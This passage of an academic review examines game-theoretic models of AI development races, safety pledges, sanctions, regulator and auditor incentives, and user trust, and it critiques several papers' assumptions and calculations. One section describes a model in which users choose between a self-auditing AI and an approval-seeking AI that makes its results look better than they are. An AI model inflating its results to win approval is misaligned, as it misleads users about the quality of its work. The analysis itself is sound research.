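Firms might not copy one another. Successful ones could instead grow and displace the rest, which is closer to biological reproduction. The 2014 paper by Wu, Bauer and colleagues proves that, among imitation rules that depend on payoff differences and treat gains and losses symmetrically, the two processes give the same fixation probabilities in every game and at every selection strength only if imitation follows the Fermi rule and reproductive success rises exponentially with payoff. Modellers nonetheless often treat the processes as interchangeable. With the popular alternative of setting reproductive success to $1 + \beta\pi$, a lone Safe developer in the race above converts the other 99 with a chance of about 1 in 1,800 instead of 1 in 14,200, although Safe still dominates in the long run.

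Firms could also calculate the best reply to what their rivals currently do. In an industry of 100 this changes little, because Unsafe is still the best reply unless at least 18 of the other 99 firms are Safe. In an industry of twelve, two Safe rivals are enough to make Safe the best reply, whereas imitators need to see four Safe firms before Safe looks better. The thresholds differ because a calculating firm counts the benefit of its own switch, while an imitator only compares what others earn, and each Safe firm it observes has one fewer Safe rival than each Unsafe firm.

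*Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* points out that imitation is less plausible when a strategy that works for one player doesn't work for another, for example because they face different opponents. It instead uses introspection, in which players revise their strategies by considering their own payoffs. The objection to imitation applies to AI developers, since a company with a large lead and one about to run out of money have little reason to copy each other.

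Reinforcement learners repeat actions that met their aspirations and avoid actions that didn't, regardless of anyone else's payoffs. If two developers in the race above keep meeting and each aspires to between 7.5 and 50 per round, they can settle only when both are Safe, because in every other combination at least one is dissatisfied. If both are content with less than 7.5, they can also settle when both are Unsafe. The outcome then depends on what developers consider good enough, which the standard model doesn't include.

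Cimini and Sánchez ran several of these rules on one prisoner's dilemma. Best reply led to complete defection. Imitation often did too, though its outcome usually depended on the network. Reinforcement learning with an aspiration between the payoffs for mutual defection and mutual cooperation led to about 30% cooperation on every network. It was the only rule they tried that reproduced what people had done in large experiments. *Aspiration dynamics generate robust predictions in heterogeneous populations* likewise finds that rules based on self-evaluation give the same prediction across many population structures, but notes that which rules people actually use is still an open question.

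### Which strategies developers can try

García and Traulsen (2012), in *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, criticise a well-known set of three strategies for repeated games: always cooperate, always defect, and tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. Han and colleagues' three strategies have the same structure. Two of the three cooperate fully among themselves, so if payoffs had no effect on which strategies spread, the population would cooperate two-thirds of the time. In the long race at $p_r = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.01$, developers follow one of the two safe strategies 60% of the time. This is below the two-thirds expected by chance, so it does not show a preference for safety.

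García and Traulsen replaced the three strategies with all eight that specify a first move and a response to each of the rival's two possible last moves. When a strategy was equally likely to change at random into any other, tit-for-tat still did best over a wide range of selection strengths. When a random change could alter only one of a strategy's three instructions, always defecting overtook tit-for-tat at a much lower selection strength.

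They also show that if some trials are more common than others, this can reverse any disadvantage in payoffs, even when all trials are rare. Safe is more common in the long run when

$$\mu_{U \to S}\,\rho_S > \mu_{S \to U}\,\rho_U,$$

where $\mu_{U \to S}$ is the rate at which Unsafe developers try Safe. Suppose that twelve firms try cutting corners ten times as often as they try adding precautions, which seems plausible when precautions are slow to build. At $\beta = 0.1$, the threshold for Safe in a short race rises only from 0.80 to 0.82, because so much money is at stake. In a long race between Always Safe and Always Unsafe without detection, it rises from 0.65 to beyond 1, so Safe loses at every level of risk.

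Leaving out a strategy can matter even more. Han and colleagues model three strategies for simplicity and acknowledge that others are possible. For example, a team in a 100-step race could be Safe for 97 rounds and then Unsafe until it finishes. It completes the race in 99 rounds, ahead of an Always Safe rival or a Conditionally Safe one, which has no time left to retaliate. Under the model's rule, its setback probability is 1.8% when $p_r = 0.9$, because only two of its 99 rounds are Unsafe. The team earns about 99 per round against either safe strategy, which earns nothing, and just under 50 against a copy of itself.

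This late shortcut can therefore take over a Safe population well inside the compliance zone. A slightly longer shortcut then beats it in the same way, and this can continue until nearly every round is Unsafe. This again happens because the first team to finish takes the whole prize. If teams divided the prize in proportion to their average speed, the two-round shortcut would lower a team's payoff against a Safe rival from 50 to 49.8.

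## What do the models say about sanctions, rewards and voluntary commitments?

Two extensions of the standard race model add governance. One lets careful developers punish or reward their rivals, and the other lets developers sign an optional but enforceable safety pledge. Both cover short races with the usual values ($B$ = 10,000, $W = 100$, $b = 4$, $c = 1$ and, in most results, $s = 1.5$). Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own. The thresholds again leave out revenue and the cost of precautions, but the worked cases include them.

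### Sanctions that slow both teams

In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, Han and colleagues add a strategy called the Punisher, which always plays Safe. If its rival played Unsafe in the previous round, the Punisher reduces the rival's speed by $s_\beta$ and gives up $s_\alpha$ of its own. It might do this by reporting the rival to the authorities or the media, or by refusing to collaborate with it. These reductions don't accumulate, so from the second round on, a rival that keeps playing Unsafe moves at $s - s_\beta$ and the Punisher at $1 - s_\alpha$.

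Suppose first that the sanction slows both teams equally. The Unsafe team stays ahead and wins the prize, but it needs more rounds to do so:

$$r = \frac{W - s_\alpha}{s - s_\alpha}.$$

The Punisher is risk dominant against Always Unsafe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1}{s + 2W/r}.$$

| Speed that each team loses | Rounds until the race ends | Imitation favours the Punisher above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67 | 0.78 |
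| 0.5 | 100 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 198 | 0.60 |
| 1.5 or more | Never | 0.33 |

The paper's text links a lower threshold to a smaller $r$. This appears to be an error, because the formula links a lower threshold to a larger $r$ and the paper recommends the strongest possible sanction.

In the last row neither team ever finishes, and the dilemma zone disappears. Han and colleagues stress that punishment can work in a race even when the punisher and the target lose the same amount, whereas in ordinary social dilemmas it promotes cooperation only if the punisher loses much less than the target.

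That finding depends on measuring payoffs per round. In the middle rows, the Unsafe team still collects the entire prize, but later. If developers compared total winnings, the threshold would stay at 0.67 until the sanction stopped the race altogether. Stopping the race also makes little sense as a remedy when a third team is competing, because that team would win.

Even where imitation favours Punishers, Always Safe can replace them by chance, allowing Always Unsafe to return. Conditionally Safe teams have the same weakness in long races.

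### When sanctions suppress useful risk-taking

A sanction that slows the Punisher less can let it overtake its rival. This happens when the Punisher keeps moving and $1 - s_\alpha$ is larger than $s - s_\beta$. With $s = 1.5$, the sanction must slow the rival by over half a step more per round than it slows the Punisher. Han and colleagues find over-regulation under this condition, meaning that Unsafe becomes less common in the innovation zone, where developers would earn more if they all chose it.

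A sanction that leaves the Unsafe team ahead can't have this effect. The threshold is then $1 - 1/(s + 2(s - s_\beta))$, which never falls below $1 - 1/s$, the point at which Safe becomes better for the group. If the Punisher wins instead, it takes the whole prize, and the threshold can fall to zero.

In a race with $p_r = 0.1$, suppose a sanction slows the Punisher by 0.3 steps per round and its rival by 1. After the first round, the Punisher moves 0.7 steps per round and its rival 0.5. The Punisher finishes after about 142 rounds.

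| Pairing | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|
| Two Unsafe teams | 69.3 each |
| Two careful teams | 51 each |
| Punisher against Unsafe | 71.5 for the Punisher, 1.7 for its rival |

Punishers earn more than Unsafe developers in any mixture of the two. With 100 developers, $\beta = 1$ and Always Safe as a third strategy, all developers play Unsafe at once only about 1% of the time in the long run. Developers then earn about 26% less than they would if they all played Unsafe. At $\beta = 0.01$, the value used in most of the paper's results, this happens about 12% of the time.

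### Rewards and free riders

Han and colleagues also add a Rewarder, which always plays Safe, raises the speed of a Safe rival by $s_\beta$ and pays for this with $s_\alpha$ of its own speed. The reward stands for sharing knowledge or staff with a careful competitor. Rewarders are risk dominant against Always Unsafe when

$$p_r > 1 - \frac{1 + s_\beta - s_\alpha}{3s}.$$

A reward that costs as much as it gives leaves the threshold at 0.78, while one that costs 1.5 and gives 3 lowers it to 0.44.

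An Always Safe team that meets a Rewarder accepts the boost, gives nothing back and wins the whole prize. Always Safe therefore displaces Rewarders, and in the dilemma zone Always Unsafe displaces Always Safe. Rewarders remain rare, although they help Safe behaviour return after an Unsafe period. Punishment reduces Unsafe behaviour in the dilemma zone at least as much as rewards do, except when a reward has a high cost but a much larger effect. When both strategies are available, Punishers displace Rewarders.

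Rewards leave the Unsafe strategy dominant in the innovation zone, so Han and colleagues consider rewards the safer choice when the risk is unknown. They would reserve strong sanctions for technologies that people can recognise early as dangerous, such as new aircraft and medical products.

Once rewards exist, Unsafe is not always best for the group. If giving a reward slows a team by 1.5 steps per round and receiving one speeds it up by 3, two Rewarders each move 2.5 steps per round while taking every precaution, whereas two Unsafe teams each move 1.5. An industry of Rewarders would then earn more than an Unsafe one at any level of risk. If Unsafe still prevails, free riding has prevented a better outcome, so it is odd to count that result in favour of rewards.

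### A pledge that developers may refuse

Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, punish broken promises instead of all Unsafe behaviour. Their mechanism has four steps:

1. Before the race, each team decides whether to pledge to play Safe in every round. Pledging can carry a small cost per round.
2. An agreement takes effect only if both teams pledge. Either may decline, and nobody punishes it for doing so.
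3. Without an agreement, a team that was willing to pledge plays Unsafe.
4. Under an agreement, a team that plays Unsafe is in breach. Its partner can slow it down at a cost to itself, as before, or an institution can do so.

The model has five strategies. Punishers pledge, keep their word and punish breaches. Quiet pledgers keep their word but do not punish breaches. Pledge-breakers pledge and then play Unsafe. Open decliners refuse to pledge, and they play Unsafe. The fifth strategy plays Safe without pledging.

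A team that openly declines to pledge can't exploit a pledger, because the pledger also cuts corners once its rival refuses. If two Safe teams earn 1 each, both teams in any race with a decliner earn $1.5(1-p_r)$. Pledgers therefore do better than decliners when $p_r$ exceeds 0.33, which is also the threshold above which Safe is better for the group. Below that value, decliners prevail and nobody sanctions them. In the worked case at $p_r = 0.1$, introducing optional pledges raises the long-run Unsafe share from about 1% to about 99%.

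Han and colleagues report the same pattern in their simulations, with open decliners dominating at low risk, Punishers in the first part of the dilemma zone, and teams that are Safe without a pledge at higher risk. They interpret a model without pledges as a compulsory rule, under which everyone has implicitly agreed to be Safe.

Much of this success comes from the pledger's threat to play Unsafe if its rival won't sign. If pledgers played Safe when a rival declined, decliners would win the whole prize, and the threshold would return to 0.78. Outcomes are similar in a variant in the paper where some pledgers play Safe even without an agreement, but Punishers in that variant still play Unsafe when a rival refuses to sign.

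The threat would also work in larger races. If five teams compete for one prize and the agreement takes effect only when all five sign, a single refusal makes everyone play Unsafe, so the team that refuses gains no advantage. The threshold is then 0.33 instead of the 0.94 found earlier for five teams. But agreements become rare, because if 80% of developers are willing to sign, only a third of five-team races have one.

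### Breaches that nobody sees or punishes

Pledges in the model bind those who sign them, but frontier AI companies revise their commitments unilaterally, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). Enforcement matters because a signatory that breaks its pledge can race ahead while its rival stays Safe, which it couldn't do if it had openly declined to sign.

In the model, a partner always notices a breach. Suppose instead that it notices a breach, and punishes it from the second round, in only some races. With the low-burden sanction from the worked case, imitation favours Punishers over pledge-breakers if the Punishers catch at least 15% of breaches at $p_r = 0.7$, 43% at $p_r = 0.5$ and 59% at the bottom of the dilemma zone. Detection therefore has to be most reliable where the risk is lowest, which is also where an accident is least likely to expose a pledge-breaker.

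Punishment can also be too expensive. If it costs both teams a full step per round, the Punisher stops moving and the pledge-breaker still wins. Punishers then prevail over pledge-breakers only above $p_r = 0.60$. At $p_r = 0.5$ and $\beta = 1$, a population without pledges plays Unsafe almost all the time. The effect of adding pledges depends on what it costs to make one:

| Cost of pledging per round | Long-run share of time all Safe |
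|---|---|
| 0 | 33% |
| 0.1 | 80% |
| 1 | 14% |

When pledging is free, pledge-breakers in an Unsafe population earn the same as open decliners, so they gain nothing by declining openly. At a cost of 0.1, open decliners earn more than pledge-breakers, and pledgers can then replace the decliners. A cost of 1 is only about 2% of what a Safe team earns, but it deters the first pledgers, who pay it while most of their rivals refuse to sign. Han and colleagues include the cost of pledging in their model, but their comparisons vary the sanction and the selection strength instead. They find pledge-breakers when punishment is inefficient, and suggest damaging a violator's public reputation as a remedy.

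### Peers or an institution

Han and colleagues also let an outside institution punish breaches. It slows the violator by $s_\beta$, and the partner loses nothing. They report outcomes similar to those with peer punishment. Unconditional sanctions again cause over-regulation at low risk, and optional pledges avoid it.

Under peer punishment, pledgers who don't punish earn as much as Punishers until a pledge-breaker appears, so they can replace Punishers by chance and leave no one to punish pledge-breakers. Pledge-breakers also never punish one another. An institution, by contrast, protects every pledger and slows both teams when two pledge-breakers meet, which makes breaking a pledge worse than declining to make one, even when pledging costs nothing.

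A small difference in when the institution's sanction starts can greatly change the outcome. At $s = 1.5$ and $s_\beta = 0.5$, the sanctioned violator moves as fast as a Safe partner. A violator that gained half a step before the sanction began wins the whole prize, and pledgers prevail over pledge-breakers only when the risk $p_r$ exceeds 0.67. If the sanction applies from the first round, the teams tie, and pledgers prevail at any positive risk. This difference comes entirely from the winner-takes-all rule. Han and colleagues also report less over-regulation but weaker results in the dilemma zone for the smaller of their two sanctions, 0.5 instead of 1.

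The institution in this model has no budget and no motives of its own, and it detects every breach. Han and colleagues concede that it would probably have to be international, since participants in an AI race can come from anywhere.

### What remains if setbacks harm outsiders?

Over-regulation is possible only where there is an innovation zone, and by the earlier calculation that zone shrinks once a setback harms people other than the developers. In the worked case at $p_r = 0.1$, if success brings outsiders no benefit, society is better off with Safe once each setback harms outsiders by more than about 1.2 times the prize. The low-cost unconditional sanction, which left developers Unsafe 1% of the time, then produces roughly the right outcome, while the optional pledge brings back the harmful outcome.

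The pledge can't correct for damage to others, because both parties consider only their own earnings. Below 0.33, developers who decline to sign still prevail, however much damage they do. A regulator could require every developer to sign, but that would restore the compulsory rule the pledge was meant to replace.

Even so, Han, Santos and colleagues state in *Voluntary safety pledges overcome over-regulation dilemma in AI development*, a short summary of this work, that sanctioned commitments lead to socially beneficial outcomes in every conceivable scenario for a short race. This holds at most where developers' earnings measure the benefit to society. Pledges are still useful where developers mainly endanger their own projects, or where the law makes them pay for the harm they cause.

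### What incentives cost

Later work examines how an institution should spend a limited budget. *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* models two firms that each choose between a more and a less profitable technology. They can pledge to choose different ones, and the firm that gets the better technology then compensates the other. An institution can reward firms for pledging, reward those that keep the pledge or punish those that break it. Every unit it spends changes a firm's payoff by one unit.

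Rewards for compliance produced more coordination than punishment at every budget tested, and their advantage was largest when the budget was small. In the game with the more profitable new technology, coordination under rewards fell steadily as the institution moved money from compliance to signing up. Under punishment, coordination had a slight peak when about a fifth of the budget went to signing up.

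This reverses the ranking of punishment and reward in most of the dilemma zone of the race model, but the two rewards work differently. A Rewarder in the race gives up some of its own speed and loses to free riders, whereas an institution pays everyone who complies. The institution therefore spends the most on rewards when the policy succeeds, while a punishment costs nothing to carry out if everyone complies. Comparing levels of coordination doesn't capture that difference.

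The ranking also varies between models of pledges. *Evolution of commitment in the spatial Public Goods Game through institutional incentives* (2024) models players who contribute to a common pool and interact with their neighbours. Cooperation reached its highest levels only when commitment thresholds were high and punishment was strong.

An institution can save money by ending rewards early. *Cost optimisation of individual-based institutional reward incentives for promoting cooperation* (2024) criticises the usual assumption that institutions reward every cooperator all the time, since cooperators may survive without rewards once they are common enough. To stop at the right time, the institution must know how many players cooperate, and the model assumes it has full information. Duong, Durbac and Han (2025), in *Cost of institutional incentives for promoting cooperation in 2×2 games*,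 study how the expected cost changes with selection strength, which ranges from almost random copying to strict imitation of success. A regulator of AI companies would need to estimate selection strength before using such results to set a budget.

### The advice to the public

In a general-audience article in The Conversation, Han, Pereira and Lenaerts urged regulators to prioritise AI "sprints" and warned that regulating "marathons" could stifle innovation. But the sanctions paper found over-regulation in short races too, when the risk was low and punishment was effective and placed little burden on the punisher. The article doesn't mention this exception or the option of sanctioning only broken pledges. A regulator who followed it could end up punishing all Unsafe behaviour in every short race, a policy the commitment paper argues against.

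## What changes when regulators, auditors and users also adapt?

In the commitment model, the institution that punishes broken pledges has no costs and gains nothing by ignoring violations. Real regulators have budgets, private auditors want to limit their expenses, and users can refuse products they don't trust. Several models therefore treat each of these groups as a separate population. Users copy other users, developers copy other developers and regulators copy other regulators, but each one's payoff depends on what the other groups do. Calculations below without a named source are this reference's own.

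### Three populations that learn separately

Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024), in *Trust AI Regulation?*, study encounters between one user, one developer and one regulator. The user either trusts the AI system and adopts it, or does not. The developer plays Safe or Unsafe. The regulator either pays to write and enforce rules or saves the money. With the values that Alalawi and colleagues use in most of their finite-population results, an encounter in which the user adopts gives these payoffs:

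| Developer | Regulator | User earns | Developer earns | Regulator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Enforces | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Safe | Does not | 4 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Unsafe | Enforces | $4\varepsilon$ | 2.5 | 3 |
| Unsafe | Does not | $4\varepsilon$ | 4 | 4 |

Adoption is worth 4 each to the user ($b_U$), the developer and the regulator ($b_R$), whose funding depends on people using AI. Precautions cost the developer $c_P = 0.5$, and the fine for playing Unsafe is $u = 1.5$. Enforcement costs the regulator $c_R = 0.5$, plus $v = 0.5$ whenever it punishes someone. Users get a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the normal benefit from an unsafe system, and $\varepsilon$ is negative if the system harms them. If the user doesn't adopt, nobody receives a benefit, but a Safe developer and an enforcing regulator still bear their costs of 0.5 each.

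Let $x$ be the share of users who trust, $y$ the share of developers who play Safe and $z$ the share of regulators who enforce. In large populations each share follows its own replicator equation, and three payoff differences determine the direction of change:

$$\text{trusting: } b_U[y + \varepsilon(1-y)], \qquad \text{Safe: } uxz - c_P, \qquad \text{enforcing: } -c_R - x(1-y)v.$$

The third is negative whatever users and developers do. Regulators collect the same funding whether they enforce or not, so enforcement only adds to their costs and dies out. Developers then pay for precautions without avoiding any fine, so Safe dies out too. A larger fine doesn't help, because no regulators are left to impose it. Users all adopt AI if unsafe AI still benefits them ($\varepsilon > 0$), and none do if it harms them.

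The result requires regulators who compete with and copy one another. Alalawi and colleagues have in mind private audit firms to which a government delegates enforcement, and their simulations use 100 regulators. A single national agency has no other regulators to compete with or copy, although it too may prefer to save money.

### Rewarding regulators for catching violations

The first remedy that Alalawi and colleagues consider is a reward, $b_{fo}$, for each Unsafe developer that a regulator catches when users have adopted the system. The payoff difference for enforcing becomes

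$$-c_R + x(1-y)(b_{fo} - v).$$

Enforcement can now raise a regulator's payoff, but only while there are violations to catch. If every developer plays Safe, an enforcing regulator again loses $c_R$, so the fully safe outcome is never stable, however large the reward. Developers and regulators cycle if all users adopt, the reward exceeds $c_R + v$ and the fine exceeds $c_P$. Violations make enforcement profitable, so regulators enforce and developers switch to Safe. Regulators then have nothing to catch and stop enforcing, and violations return.

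Averaged over such a cycle, the shares are

$$\text{Safe developers: } 1 - \frac{c_R}{b_{fo} - v}, \qquad \text{enforcing regulators: } \frac{c_P}{u}.$$

In Alalawi and colleagues' large-population examples, $b_{fo} - v = 1.5$, so on average two-thirds of developers are Safe and a third of regulators enforce. The size of the fine appears only in the second formula, so doubling it would halve enforcement without changing the average share of Safe developers. To raise that share to 95%, the reward would have to be 10.5, more than twice what a developer earns from a sale.

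Users may keep trusting through the bad phases if unsafe AI isn't too harmful. With these values, a population in which nearly everyone trusts stays that way if $\varepsilon$ is above −2, meaning that an unsafe system does less than twice as much harm as a safe one does good. But this depends on how the populations learn. In Alalawi and colleagues' finite-population version, trust never develops once $\varepsilon$ is negative. Mutations are rare in that version, so each population is nearly always uniform, and users facing an entirely Unsafe industry leave before enforcement returns. In large populations that change continuously, users face a mixture of safe and unsafe systems and can judge it by its average.

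### Trust that depends on the regulator's record

The second remedy changes the users. Regulators now have a public reputation, and conditional users adopt AI only if the regulator is known to enforce. A lax regulator loses its funding with them, so the payoff difference for enforcing becomes

$$-c_R + b_R x + (b_{fo} - v)x(1-y).$$

This can be positive even if every developer plays Safe. The state in which users trust, developers play Safe and regulators enforce is stable when $b_R > c_R$ and $u > c_P$. These conditions don't depend on the harm from unsafe AI or the reward for catching violations. In the simulations with an enforcement cost of 0.5, conditional trust led to safe, widely adopted AI for both positive and negative $\varepsilon$ and at every reward tested.

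Conditional trust can also move the population out of the state where nobody adopts. When no regulator enforces, a conditional user never adopts and earns 0, the same as a user who distrusts everyone. Conditional users can therefore become common by chance. Once they make up more than a seventh of all users, regulators gain from enforcing even without a reward.

At an enforcement cost of 5 the remedy fails, because regulators would spend more than the 4 they receive. Conditional trust then makes users worse off if unsafe AI would still have benefited them, because they wait for an approval that regulators can't afford to give. Alalawi and colleagues consider high costs plausible for advanced AI, because evaluators compete with developers for computing power and skilled staff. They recommend that governments build their own capacity to assess AI, subsidise promising evaluators and publish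 information that lets users tell good regulators from bad ones.

The second model leaves out users who trust unconditionally. When every regulator enforces, unconditional users get the same payoff as conditional users and can replace them by chance, much as Always Safe can replace Conditionally Safe in a long race. Some replacement does no harm, because in an industry where everyone is Safe and every user adopts, regulators still do better by enforcing as long as more than an eighth of users ($c_R/b_R$) would leave a lax regulator. If all users are conditional but recognise a lax regulator only some of the time, the same threshold applies to how often they recognise one.

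### How to pay an auditor

Bova and colleagues study a regulatory market, in which governments pay private regulators to oversee AI companies. They find that bounty incentives, which reward regulators for catching violations, destabilise this market. Their alternative, the vigilant incentive, pays a regulator unless it fails to detect unsafe behaviour. They attribute the vigilant incentive's success to AI companies' sensitivity to how likely a regulator is to catch them.

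An example shows why that sensitivity matters. Suppose a careful auditor spends 0.5 and catches every violation, while a careless one spends nothing and catches a fifth. Either scheme pays 1. Companies play Safe if their auditor is careful and Unsafe otherwise.

| | Careful auditor earns | Careless auditor earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty | −0.5 | 0.2 |
| Vigilant pay | 0.5 | 0.2 |

If auditors are paid bounties for finding violations, a careful auditor never collects one because it deters violations. A careless auditor attracts violations and sometimes finds one, so it does collect bounties. If auditors are instead paid for vigilance, they lose no income by deterring violations, and a careless auditor loses four-fifths of its income.

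If companies ignored the quality of their auditor, the advantage would disappear. Careful auditing would then pay under either scheme only if more than 62.5% of companies were Unsafe. Vigilant pay would still give auditors an income when everyone was Safe, which could keep them in business, but it wouldn't give them a reason to be careful.

Someone must also discover the violations that auditors miss. In the example, vigilant pay has to exceed 0.625 for careful auditing to win if every missed violation is discovered, and 1.25 if only half are. Bova and colleagues say that a regulatory market needs a vigilant government regulator to assess its effects, and they treat the quality of detection as a crucial measure of the market's health. They still expect such markets to balance safety against over-regulation much better than direct government regulation when the risks are uncertain. But the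 government regulator is not part of the competition between auditors, and the problem that Alalawi and colleagues identified could recur with the regulator if careful supervision costs it money and earns it nothing.

### When checking is costly

Users in Alalawi and colleagues' model learn a regulator's reputation for free. Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Trust or Check?*, make checking costly and define trust as checking less often. One user and one developer interact for several rounds, ten in their examples. The developer is Safe or Unsafe throughout, and the user follows one of five strategies:

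- Always adopt, without checking.
- Never adopt.
- Adopt at first, check every round, and stop using the system if it proves unsafe.
- Check every round until the developer has been Safe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time. This is earned trust.
- Check every round until the developer has been Unsafe three times in a row, then check only a quarter of the time whether it has improved. This is earned distrust.

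The model has no population of regulators. An Unsafe developer whose user adopts pays a fixed penalty. Each round of use is worth 4 to the developer, and precautions reduce its payoff by 0.5. In several examples the penalty is only 0.1, so it can't deter anyone by itself.

Users who check a developer's behaviour can make Safe the more profitable strategy. A Safe developer earns 3.5 per round from every adopter. An Unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, but averages only 0.39 over ten rounds from those who do, because they leave after the first round. If all users adopt at first, Safe earns more when at least 11.4% of them check.

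The difficulty is that checking a Safe developer is a waste of money. Users who never check earn more, they become more common, and eventually Unsafe pays again. Bashir and colleagues find three simple outcomes that can be stable in large populations:

| Outcome | Stable when |
|---|---|
| Unsafe AI that nobody adopts | Unsafe AI harms users |
| Unsafe AI that everybody adopts | Unsafe AI benefits users, and the penalty is below the cost of precautions |
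| Safe AI that everybody adopts without checking | The penalty is above the cost of precautions |

The first and third outcomes can both be stable under the same conditions, in which case where the populations start determines which one they reach. Trust-based strategies don't add another stable outcome, but they influence which one the populations reach and how quickly.

When the penalty is too low and unsafe AI is harmful, the cost of checking matters most. In the examples, a user who leaves an Unsafe developer after one round gains an average of 0.72 per round. If users either check every round or never check, the populations cycle, and the average share of Unsafe developers is the cost of a check divided by 0.72, or 14% at a cost of 0.1 and 69% at 0.5. If the checkers use earned trust instead, the averages fall to 7% and 52%, because these users check less often when developers are Safe.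 Bashir and colleagues rule out a balance between users who check and users who don't, but the inequality they rely on holds only if unsafe AI benefits users.

Their own simulations show a similar progression as the cost of checking rises. At a low cost, developers quickly became Safe. At a cost of 0.5, safety rose and fell repeatedly. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

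Bashir and colleagues then replaced imitation with Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but safety collapsed at a different checking cost. When agents tried a random strategy 1% of the time, safety had disappeared at a checking cost of 2. When they did so 10% of the time, 56% of developers were still Safe at that cost. Random trials keep some users checking, and a small minority of checkers is enough to discipline developers.

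These results weaken the case for conditional trust as a remedy. Checking is least worthwhile once it has worked, so users will tend to stop collecting information about regulators if doing so takes money or effort. Safe AI is stable even if nobody checks when the penalty is high enough, but that is because the model imposes the penalty automatically. If regulators impose it only because users would otherwise leave, they lose that reason when users adopt without checking, and would stop enforcing the penalty.

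Bashir and colleagues conclude that governments should make AI systems easier to check, for example through accessible audits and standard documentation, and should also impose meaningful sanctions. This approach is more robust than relying on users or penalties alone, because when checking is easy, a few users keep doing it even while the industry behaves well.

### Governments, firms and users

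Researchers have built many similar games with a government, firms and users, on subjects including crowdsourcing and open data. *Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example about AI. In its game, firms publish true or false content, users adopt or ignore it, and governments regulate or do nothing.

True content costs a firm $C_1$. If users adopt it, the firm earns $R_1$ and avoids a reputational loss $L_1$. A government that regulates pays truthful firms a reward $F$ and fines the others $\alpha F$. Users pay $C_2$ to adopt content, then gain $V_1$ if it is true or lose $V_2$ if it is false. Users who ignore content lose $L_2$. By regulating, the government pays $C_3$, gains $B_g$ and avoids a loss $D_g$. It also earns $R_2$ if it regulates and users adopt true content.

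| Content | Users | Government | Stable when |
|---|---|---|---|
| False | Ignore | Idle | $V_2 + C_2 > L_2$; $B_g + D_g < C_3$ |
| False | Ignore | Regulates | $F(1+\alpha) < C_1$; $V_2 + C_2 > L_2$; $B_g + D_g > C_3$ |
| False | Adopt | Idle | $R_1 + L_1 < C_1$; $V_2 + C_2 < L_2$; $B_g + D_g < C_3$ |
| False | Adopt | Regulates | $F(1+\alpha) + R_1 + L_1 < C_1$; $V_2 + C_2 < L_2$; $B_g + D_g > C_3$ |
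| True | Ignore | Idle | Never |
| True | Ignore | Regulates | $F(1+\alpha) > C_1$; $V_1 + L_2 < C_2$; $B_g + D_g > C_3$ |
| True | Adopt | Idle | $R_1 + L_1 > C_1$; $V_1 + L_2 > C_2$; $B_g + D_g + R_2 < C_3$ |
| True | Adopt | Regulates | $F(1+\alpha) + R_1 + L_1 > C_1$; $V_1 + L_2 > C_2$; $B_g + D_g + R_2 > C_3$ |

These conditions follow from the paper's equations. Its table mistakenly includes $R_2$ in the second row, where there is no true content for the government to earn anything from.

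In Li and colleagues' model, regulation and market incentives must be combined to suppress misinformation only when each is too small by itself. Their conclusion that neither can suppress it alone is too general. In the seventh row, firms publish true content without any regulation because sales and reputation more than cover its cost. If $F(1+\alpha)$ exceeds $C_1$, regulation makes true content the better choice whatever users do. For example, in one of their simulations with the reward held at 2, raising the fine from 2 to 20 changed the outcome from false content that users ignored to true content that they adopted, for all 64 starting points.

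For each outcome they simulated, Li and colleagues chose parameter values that satisfied the conditions for it, rather than taking the values from data, and then confirmed that the populations reached that outcome. The cost of true content, for example, is 10 in three of the simulations and 20 in the fourth. These simulations check the algebra but don't test whether real firms behave this way.

Enforcement survives in this model because governments gain $B_g$ by regulating and lose $D_g$ by staying idle, even if all content is true. Li and colleagues describe $D_g$ as damage from the spread of misinformation, so it would make more sense for it to be zero when there is none. Suppose that both payoffs arise only when firms publish false content. In the example that ends with truthful firms and active regulation, the government would then gain 4 from regulating at a cost of 10, so it would stop,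 and the outcome that Li and colleagues recommend would no longer be stable.

### An AI that audits itself

*The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) replaces the external auditor with an AI system that audits its own actions. Users choose between this system and one that seeks their approval and makes its results look better than they are. The self-auditing system scores each possible action for four kinds of harm (greed, ego, aggression and deceit) and chooses the one with the lowest weighted total. Users compare experiences and switch systems according to the Fermi rule.

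If users' readiness to respond to other people's experiences meets certain conditions, the self-auditing system takes over once its share passes a critical share below one half. The community must be large enough for selection to favour this system. For example, more than ten members must form independent judgements if the critical share is 40%. But the community must also be small enough to pass the critical share by chance before its resources run out, and this maximum size grows only with the logarithm of those resources.

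A system can win the competition and still leave the community worse off. Suppose the audit counts only deceit, while the community cares equally about deceit and greed. If the system reduces harm from deceit by 2 and increases harm from greed by 3, the audit records an improvement of 2, but the community is worse off by 1. Lewis-Sandy finds that such a system can take over only if it is considerably more useful to individual users than its rival. If it is less useful than its rival, a badly aligned audit usually prevents adoption, which at least makes the failure visible.

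Lewis-Sandy also finds that a harmful self-auditing system can't be dislodged once everyone uses it, because the community's record of harm stops growing. That conclusion depends largely on the model's assumption that only the approval-seeking system's actions add to the record. If people also recorded harm from the self-auditing system, they would have evidence against it.

Lewis-Sandy checked much of the mathematics in Lean 4, a proof assistant that verifies each logical step by computer. The check makes errors very unlikely in the algebra and in the bounds for populations of a given size, including the limit on how large a community can be. It doesn't cover the approximate formula for waiting times in large communities, which rests on separate hypotheses. The check also can't establish Lewis-Sandy's stated assumptions that users recognise unfulfilled promises and share their experiences,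 and that one number can summarise what a community knows.

### Which conclusions depend on a single payoff?

In the models by Alalawi et al., Bashir et al. and Li et al., developers take precautions when the expected loss from skipping them exceeds the cost of taking them. The models agree because they describe developers' choices in nearly the same way, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Trust AI Regulation?*, *Trust or Check?* and *Both eyes open* also share a co-author, Han.

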